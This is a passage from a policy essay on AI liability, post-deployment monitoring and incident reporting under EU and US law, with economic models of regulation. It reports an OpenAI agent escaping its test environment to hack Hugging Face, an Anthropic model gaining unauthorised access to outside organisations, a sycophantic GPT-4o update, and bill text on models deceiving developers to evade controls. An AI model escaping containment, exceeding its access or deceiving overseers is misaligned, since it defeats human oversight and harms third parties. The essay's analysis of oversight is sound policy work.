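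The period for judging whether a defect was discoverable continues after release, for as long as the developer controls the product. If a researcher publishes a flaw in March, the developer leaves the model unchanged, and the flaw causes an injury in April, the developer will struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

The harder problem is how to describe the defect. If it is the use of that particular command on that boiler, the defence may often succeed. But the defence will almost always fail if the defect is "a tendency to do harmful things that no test revealed", because developers have known for years that models can do things that tests miss, so the defect was discoverable. The preamble favours claimants, since it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. However, the defence itself contains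 no exception for AI.

An English case under the 1985 directive, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), gives claimants some support. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some of its blood carried the infection but argued that it could not tell which bags. The judge rejected the defence, reasoning that a producer who knows of a risk and supplies the product anyway must bear that risk. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the blood service knew which disease its blood might carry, whereas a developer may know only that its tests are incomplete.

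Countries may also remove the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation. The boiler's owner might therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Germany on the same evidence.

All 27 member states had to adapt their law to the Directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft legislation. Germany promulgated its law on 27 October, but Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Delay matters because a claimant generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria acts, its courts will have to apply the 1988 statute,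 reading it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

A companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the losses that the product rules leave out. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease claims based on fault, mainly through disclosure of evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules and Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough. Accidents with agents had revived the issue, including some during testing, before any product was on sale, as Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

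### When another company has changed the model

A patient who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice may be dealing with two companies, one that trained the model and one that fine-tuned it for medical questions. Under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. If the fine-tuning caused the bad advice, the fine-tuner pays. It can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in a part of the product it had not affected. This can be hard to prove, because fine-tuning adjusts parameters throughout a model, and an expert may be unable to tell which company's training produced a given behaviour.

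If both companies are liable, the patient can collect the full sum from either. A contract between the companies may settle how they divide the payment, but it cannot reduce what they owe the patient. This helps when the fine-tuner is a start-up with no money. The Rhode Island proposal of 2025 would protect the patient less well in that case. The developer would not be strictly liable if the intermediary could have anticipated the harm, so the patient might be left with a claim against a company that cannot pay.

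In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg argue that a company that modifies a model enough to become its new provider under the AI Act should also become its new manufacturer for product liability, so that the same company carries both sets of duties. Their test for a substantial modification combines the amount of computing power used with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. The risk assessment is meant to catch dangerous fine-tuning that uses little computing power.

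### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict product liability to software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The leading AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. His mother alleged that he had become addicted to a companion app before his death. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, the court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect lies in its design rather than in its ideas or expressions.

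That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its design shows almost entirely in what it writes. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a tendency to agree with everything a distressed user writes could be classified either way. European courts may face a similar difficulty, because the new Directive does not treat information as a product.

*Garcia* resolved little because the court decided only that the claims could go forward, and the parties settled before it reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Companies still contest whether product liability law applies to chatbots. In a group of California cases over psychological harm, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", the National Law Review reports. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product in three suits over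 the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* covers its motion). Google contends that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, in a case described in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

A claimant who cannot establish strict product liability can still sue for negligence and may win compensation. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show what the company should have done differently, which is the hardest part of the case when a hidden capability caused the harm.

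State governments have also begun to sue. Eight attorneys general filed cases against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and California followed in November.

### Objections to making developers pay

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects to putting duties on the developer of a general-purpose model. He argues that a model does nothing until someone builds it into a system and uses it, so the law should regulate deployment rather than release. Nobody can guarantee that a general tool will never be misused. A large company can respond to liability by keeping its model on its own servers and monitoring its customers, but a developer that publishes its model's parameters can't. Howard therefore fears that such duties would end open development and concentrate power in a few companies.

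The objection is strongest against liability for deliberate misuse by others. Weil's agent differs because its user wanted a legitimate business and the wrongful plan originated in the model. A rule limited to such cases would largely spare the makers of general tools. Rhode Island's 2025 bill would still cover unmodified copies of an open-weight model that the developer could no longer correct. The 2026 version would cover anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model of any size, so hobbyists would have good reason to worry about it.

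Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks liability is premature. He argues that norms about AI are still forming, that judges and state governments lack technical expertise, and that fifty different sets of state rules would burden small developers most. In 2025 he supported a ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

Weil replies that officials' limited expertise is a reason to prefer liability to detailed rules, since liability leaves companies to choose the precautions. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to judge whether a safety technique was good enough, although it must still decide what caused the injury. He answers the patchwork objection by arguing that negligence law is much the same in every state, and that strict liability requires no compliance work that could vary. This last answer is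 inadequate, because the two Rhode Island proposals, made only a year apart, differ over which developers are liable, to whom, and with what defences. If two neighbouring states each adopted a different one, a developer's liability would differ between them. Weil himself sees a case for a federal liability rule.

Dean Ball, who wrote the framework for private governance discussed earlier, would replace some tort liability with private oversight. Government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that chose to join. Certified developers would get a safe harbour, which would protect them from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the model. Developers would know in advance what was expected of them, and specialists could revise the standards faster than legislatures or courts could.

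But a developer inside the safe harbour has no financial reason to prevent misuse beyond what its certifier requires, and an injured person may be unable to get compensation. Certifiers may also compete for clients by being lenient. Ball answers that government could revoke a negligent certifier's authorisation, which would end the protection of all its clients. That would deter leniency if a government were willing to expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once.

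### Insurers as private regulators

Liability gives developers a reason to buy insurance, and an insurer that will pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless companies more, demand an audit, or refuse to insure them. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, and its inspectors learned from each explosion. An AI insurer could similarly limit what an agent may buy without human approval, and charge lower premiums to companies whose agents made fewer costly mistakes. Unlike a public regulator, an insurer loses money if its standards are too lax and customers if they are too strict.

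This works for losses that are frequent and moderate, such as wrong refunds or corrupted files, because the insurer can compare many claims. For a catastrophe, it has no claims history and little idea which precautions help. Losses may also arrive together, since a flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same hour. Insurers protect themselves with exclusions and payout caps, but an insurer whose exposure stops at $50 million has no financial interest in whether the damage reaches $1 billion. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions before the European rules apply.

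Governments can make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. The American nuclear industry shows how this can work for very large accidents. Operators must buy private insurance for a first layer of damage and share the cost of a second layer among themselves, and the law caps their liability at the total of the two. The cap keeps the industry insurable but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

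*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a way to hold developers liable for uninsurable risks. When a model causes a modest injury that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages in proportion to the disaster that didn't happen. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. For this to work, the dangerous model has to cause a smaller accident first, and the court has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred, which a licensing authority would also struggle to do.

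## The case for continuous monitoring

An accident involving an AI model may take years to reach court, if anyone sues at all. Supporters of continuous monitoring want an authority to learn of such accidents within days, so that the developer can correct or withdraw the model before the same fault causes more damage.

### Why the duty should outlast the release

As companion apps show, tests before release reveal little about who will use a model and for what. Supporters conclude that the only way to find out is to observe the model in use. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, prompts, connected tools and surrounding software. Users and deployers choose most of these after release.

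A hosted model can also change after release, because its developer can retrain it, extend its memory or connect it to new tools at any time, possibly without customers noticing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, then withdrew it within days after they complained. Under a licence, someone would have had to decide whether that update was big enough to need a new application, whereas a continuing duty to monitor applies to whatever version people are using.

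Supporters of continuous monitoring expect most harm to start small, or to build up slowly enough for someone to notice and respond, so they don't have to claim that monitoring prevents the first injury. This expectation is reasonable for bad medical advice or loneliness, but much less so for a pandemic.

### From usage data to a decision

A monitoring regime starts by collecting data held by several parties. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments combine information about how companies integrate a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. The table adapts their scheme.

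| Information | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, answers and use of tools | The developer, if it runs the model on its own servers | What happened to the user afterwards |
| The product's design, its customers and their complaints | The deployer | The same fault in other companies' products |
| Injuries, thefts and other harm | Users, hospitals, police, insurers, journalists | Often, whether a model played any part |

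Suppose a chain of clinics builds an appointment assistant on a hosted model, and patients start asking it how to change their doses. The developer has the conversations but hasn't been told that the product was only meant to book appointments. The clinics know that but may never read the conversations. A hospital that treats an overdose knows about the injury but probably not about the chatbot. Someone has to connect all three records to see the pattern.

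The next step is to separate real threats from false alarms. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are serious attempts to plan an attack. An automatic filter that catches 95 per cent of the attempts and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand produces 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. A slower model could then review the flagged conversations. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real attempts and dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms, people still have to read about 1,085 conversations a day to find about 85 attempts, and the other 15 or so are missed.

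Filters like these detect only the uses they were designed to detect. To discover an unforeseen use, a developer can group conversations by topic and see which groups are growing. This might be how a developer first notices that people are asking an appointment assistant about doses. Medicines regulators face a related problem when they look for side effects in doctors' reports.

Once the developer has a credible signal, it reports to the authority and reassesses the risk. It might repeat its original tests with the prompts and tools from the incident, check which assumptions in its earlier assessment have failed, and ask other deployers whether they have seen the same problem. The response can then be gradual, starting with the clinics telling the assistant to refuse questions about doses. If the fault turned up elsewhere, the developer could add a filter, switch off a tool, limit access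 to vetted customers, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. For downloaded copies, it can do little more than issue a warning.

### Deadlines in European law

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must document such incidents and include possible corrections in their reports.

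The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, does. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a developer that looks less carefully has a later deadline.

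After the initial report, signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They have to explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must also follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, downstream developers and other outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

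### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

Under enforcement powers in force since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand information and require corrections. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

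The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties.

Two incidents from the summer first tested these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article.

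On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk (2026)) summarises the questions. By early December the Commission had not publicly ordered a restriction or recall, or fined either company, but four months is too short a time to tell whether it would.

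### American duties, in force and proposed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within set deadlines (reproduced by Counsel Stack). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will add a shorter deadline.

Two bills in Congress would create federal incident-reporting duties. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier AI developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would combine incident reports with audits and a power to suspend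 models. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure |
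| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days | |

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters or the loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An escape like the one at OpenAI, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, would probably be reportable under the FRONTIER Act as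 a loss of control. California could require a report only if the model's behaviour met a similar standard for deception.

The bill's other duties increase with a developer's size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan, and normally report every three months on risks from its internal use of models. The rule on paying the auditor is the same as the rule on paying evaluators in Anthropic's draft.

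Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period would count as "very large". In addition to an annual compliance check, they would have to hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan itself is adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the corrections are adequate. If the verifier concluded that a new capability had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

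This last rule comes closest in these texts to a duty tied to a hidden capability, but it works only if the verifier notices the capability. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its government licence.

Developers that broke the reporting or verification rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal would require a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order in a hearing. The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to report incidents or undergo audits for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and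 an Illinois statute as targets.

### Evidence from 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) provides some evidence on whether companies would notice their own failures. The study started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026 after removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that fitted poorly. It then used automated analysis, mostly keyword searches, to look for evidence that companies had taken the steps set out in the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST.

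Of the 480 incidents, 77.1 per cent contained no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. Where the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents was relevant, 82.9 per cent of cases contained no evidence of a report. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 per cent of all incidents, but typically after the harm and under outside pressure. The companies' own monitoring detected only 24 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 to light.

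Mumtaz and colleagues put most emphasis on comparing these two groups. They coded companies as at least partly compliant with the AI Act in 87.5 per cent of the cases the companies detected themselves, against 5.3 per cent of the others. They warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that their coding for Article 72 used the method of detection as evidence of monitoring. A case that a company had found itself was therefore likely to count as compliant by definition, so the gap cannot show that monitoring makes companies comply.

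The 77.1 per cent does not measure lawbreaking either. Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, rather than general-purpose models, and these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Some of the incidents happened before the Act existed. A company may also have monitored its system without journalists reporting it. The public record contained too little information to judge 92.2 per cent of the 219 cases relevant to data protection.

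The study does support the more modest conclusion that outsiders discover most of the AI failures that become public. Even this is somewhat exaggerated, because faults that companies find and quietly fix seldom enter the database. Still, the finding is a good reason to give outsiders a formal way to report problems.

### Private conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, often believing that nobody else will read what they write. A duty to monitor gives companies a legal reason to examine those conversations, and may give governments a way to obtain them.

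Developers can make monitoring less intrusive by having a model summarise each conversation, leave out identifying details, and group the summaries. Analysts then see only how many people are asking about doses. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. Human reviewers could then open individual conversations only after a serious alarm.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The Commission reasons that early signs of a serious incident are often scattered, short-lived and easily overwritten, so providers should track relevant information continuously before anything goes wrong (described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But data protection law aims to keep no more personal data than necessary. A developer could keep flagged conversations for years and delete the rest after a few weeks, but if nobody anticipated the harm, no filter will have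 flagged the conversations that investigators need.

### Incidents that nobody reports

A company that reports an incident risks an investigation, bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant's lawyer may still find it useful.

The rules also leave doubt about which incidents companies must report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security failure known as the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Whether the Hugging Face hack had to be reported is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises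 the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests at all. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the hack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

Better definitions would help, but they are hard to write. The United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

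Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also cover near misses, where serious harm failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user lacking the skill to carry out a plan. This could give an authority evidence that would not reach a court, since nobody has an injury to sue over. It would also produce many more reports, and a developer that looked hard for near misses would appear more dangerous than one that didn't.

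An authority can rely less on developers for information if it also hears from other people. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the blog post.

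### Warnings without the power to act

Incident reports protect people only if someone responds to them. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek fines from developers that fail to report, but it gives no official the power to withdraw a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would provide that power only for the largest risks, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* also notes. The risk must be imminent and involve a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in Anthropic's draft. A model that gave thousands of patients slightly wrong doses, one at a time, would not qualify. The verifier might not consider the problem either, because its task is limited to catastrophic risk.

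The Commission has broader powers and can fine a company that ignores its request to restrict a model, but it has few people to enforce the rules. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, put the new enforcement team at 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

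The Office has so few staff that it has to rely heavily on what developers say about their own models. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups ask the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' statements about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

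## The case for combining the three

A monitoring authority depends on developers for information, a court can collect only the money a defendant has, and a licensing authority relies on tests that may miss something. Because these tools have different weaknesses, a government might do better by combining them. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly with mathematical models of accidents, and some have recently applied such models to AI.

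### Shavell's four questions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. By regulation, Shavell means a standard that a company must meet before it may start, so a licence is the closest match.

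A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of someone who cuts down a tree and hits the neighbour's garage. Liability works well here because the owner knows the tree better than any official does, can probably pay for a garage and can't hide what happened. The legal system also costs nothing unless the tree hits something. Liability works less well for asbestos, because the damage may exceed the company's assets and a person with lung cancer may be unable to prove that it came from the workplace.

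Developers know more about their general-purpose AI models than governments do, which is a reason to favour liability. But nobody knows about a hidden capability before it appears, and governments know some things that developers don't, such as which details about a pathogen would help a weapons programme.

A large developer can pay for the consequences of a wrong medical answer, but no company could pay for a pandemic. A developer worth $60 million would lose $60 million whether its model caused $60 million of damage or $60 billion, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to guard against the larger disaster.

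Whether anyone sues depends on the harm. A patient who followed a chatbot's advice about a dose probably still has a record of the conversation. The victim of a phishing email can't tell which AI model wrote it, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit.

Liability costs little to run when nothing goes wrong, whereas an authority has to examine harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The small number of frontier developers keeps the cost of examining models down.

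### Why a modest standard and liability work together

Shavell models a government that uses both safety regulation and liability. Companies can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. The harm an accident would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 across companies, and each company knows its own figure. The regulator knows only how the figures are distributed, so it has to set one standard for every company.

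If the regulator relies on the standard alone, it can at best require the level of care that suits the average company, which is $86.12 in Shavell's example. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability alone, more dangerous companies take more care, but still too little, because some victims never sue and no company can lose more than it owns. In the earlier formula for a developer's costs, x + p(x)D, the damages D become q · min(h, y), where q is the chance of a lawsuit, h the harm and y the company's assets.

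| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool on its own | Best standard alongside liability | Companies that the standard affects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 | All |

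When companies have $80,000 and victims sue nine times out of ten, the combination beats either tool alone. Liability already leads most companies to spend more than $70, so the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safer ones unnecessary spending. When companies have $60,000 and only half of the victims sue, liability is so weak that no company does more than the standard requires. Shavell proves more generally that combining them is best unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the standard, or so complete that no standard is necessary.

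For AI, this suggests requiring all frontier developers to run a fairly short list of tests, and using liability to give developers who know their models are riskier a reason to test further. This works only if developers who pass the tests can still be sued, which Dean Ball's proposed safe harbour would prevent.

Once the possible harm exceeds a company's assets, liability gives the company no further reason to take care as the harm grows. Society therefore has to rely mainly on the regulatory standard to prevent a catastrophe.

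In an extended version of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. Companies expect a shared danger to add $10,000 to the harm, while the regulator knows whether the true figure is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $0, $70 or $81, respectively. A government with secret intelligence about weapons could use a standard this way. But Shavell assumes that somebody knows each part of the risk beforehand, so his model doesn't cover a danger that nobody discovers until after release.

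### Twelve months of an AI model

An invented example shows how learning over time matters. Suppose an AI model is worth $10 million a month to society for 12 months. There is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden capability, which would cause $150 million of harm a month for as long as the model is in use. Without any control, the benefits are $120 million and the expected harm is $180 million, so society loses $60 million on average.

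Now suppose an authority requires a two-month test before release. The test catches half of the bad models and never rejects a good one. A good model is then in use for ten months and yields 100. Since 90 per cent of models are good, they add 90 to the average. The 5 per cent that are bad and pass the test each lose 140 a month for ten months, which subtracts 70 and leaves an average of +20 per model.

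Under monitoring, the developer releases the model immediately, and the authority withdraws a bad one after two months. Good models contribute 108, which is 90 per cent of 120. Bad models lose 140 a month for two months, which averages 28 across all models, so the net result is +80. Monitoring does better because the test delays every good model and still misses half of the bad ones.

This ranking doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Monitoring would still be better if withdrawal took six months, and the test would have to catch about 93 per cent of the bad models to match monitoring. Whether real tests and monitoring perform that well is an empirical question.

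The order reverses if the monthly harm becomes a single loss of 2,000 in the first month of use. The test now gives −5, because the bad models that pass it reduce the result by 95. Monitoring gives −90, which is worse than having no control (−80), because the authority withdraws the model after the damage and so gives up the remaining benefits without preventing any harm. Keeping the model off the market would give 0, which is better than any of these.

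| | Harm of 150 a month | Single loss of 2,000 | Either, equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | −60 | −80 | −70 |
| Two-month test | +20 | −5 | +7.5 |
| Monitoring | +80 | −90 | −5 |
| Test and monitoring | +76 | −9 | +33.5 |

Combining the test with monitoring is slightly worse than the better single tool when everyone knows which kind of harm to expect. But when a model has a hidden capability, people may not know which kind to expect. If a bad model is equally likely to cause either kind, the combination is clearly best.

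Liability can be added to the case of monthly harm by assuming that the developer earns the whole benefit and pays part of the harm. If the developer expects to keep the model in use all year, it compares earnings of 120 with its share of an expected harm of 180, so liability deters release only if it expects to pay more than two-thirds of the harm. Once it knows that the model is bad, it compares earnings of 10 a month with its share of 150, so it will withdraw the model if it expects to pay more than one-fifteenth. Liability that is too weak to prevent a release may therefore still lead the developer to withdraw a model that proves harmful.

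However, a developer that expects to pay for only part of the harm its model causes has less reason to monitor for that harm. Suppose the developer expects to pay one-third. Monitoring that leads it to withdraw the model after two months is worth 40 to the developer but 140 to society. If monitoring costs 60, the developer won't pay for it voluntarily, which is a good reason to require it by law.

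A judgment-proof developer is most dangerous when the harm comes as a single loss. If it can pay at most 1,000 and the chance of an accident is 10%, its expected payment is 100, so it will release a model that earns it 120 even if the release leaves society 80 worse off on balance. After one accident has taken everything it owns, it would pay nothing for a second.

All these figures assume that somebody knows the probability of a hidden capability, that people notice the harm and trace it to the model, and that withdrawal ends it. Monitoring beats the test at any probability when the harm is monthly, but the probability matters much more when the harm is a single loss. If the chance is 1 per cent instead of 10, releasing the model without control yields 100 and testing it first yields 89.5, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether to test.

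Monitoring achieves nothing if nobody notices the monthly harm. If the model is open-weight and half of its use continues after withdrawal, monitoring yields only 10, which is less than the test yields.

### When society gains more than the developer

In the example, the developer earned the whole benefit. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) examines what happens when other people receive some of it. In the paper's model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The company pays for tests before launch, and more evidence arrives while people use the product. Each piece of evidence raises or lowers everyone's confidence that the product is good.

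The best policy for society is to launch the product once confidence is high enough, abandon it if tests reduce confidence too far, and withdraw it if later evidence is bad. Launching the product requires more confidence than keeping it on the market. An authority might want to be 90 per cent sure before approving an AI model but withdraw it only if its confidence fell below 60 per cent.

Without regulation, the company in this model would skip the tests, launch the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns as much from a bad product as from a good one. If the company collects the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm is enough to produce the best outcome. But if much of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine that also protects people who haven't had it, full liability makes the company give up on promising products too early.

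When the benefit to others is small or moderate, the authority should control launch and withdrawal, and liability should stay in force to keep the company from testing too long. A company that would profit even from a bad product has reason to keep testing a doubtful one in the hope of a lucky run of results, even when society would be better off abandoning it. When the benefit to others is large, the company tests too little, so Henry and colleagues recommend abolishing liability and approving products more readily. Governments did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic when they promised vaccine companies legal indemnity.

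By this reasoning, a developer that charges for access to its model has only a weak claim to immunity from liability, and one that gives away an open-weight model has a better one. But the argument for dropping liability depends on an authority being able to withdraw a bad product, and nobody can withdraw copies of a model that have already been downloaded.

In the model, harm continues while the product is in use. Henry and colleagues note that if the harm is instead a single accident with a fixed payment, liability no longer makes the company withdraw the product, because it owes the money either way. The authority then has to order the withdrawal.

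### When withdrawal is costly

Withdrawing an AI model breaks the products that customers have built on it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that faces such costs. The regulator can block an activity at the start, or allow it, observe its effects and then decide whether to undo it. After observing the effects, it will undo the activity only if the future harm exceeds the cost of doing so. It may therefore leave in place an activity that it would have blocked if it had known the effects from the start.

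They conclude that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects more harm than good and the activity would be hard to undo. If the activity is easy to undo, the regulator should allow it even if it looks harmful on average, in order to learn from it. In the worked example, an AI model's expected value rose from −60 to +80 once the authority could withdraw it after two months. In their model, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for allowing the activity, because there is more to learn. People who cite uncertainty as a reason to hold AI models back are therefore assuming, often without saying so, that a release is hard to undo.

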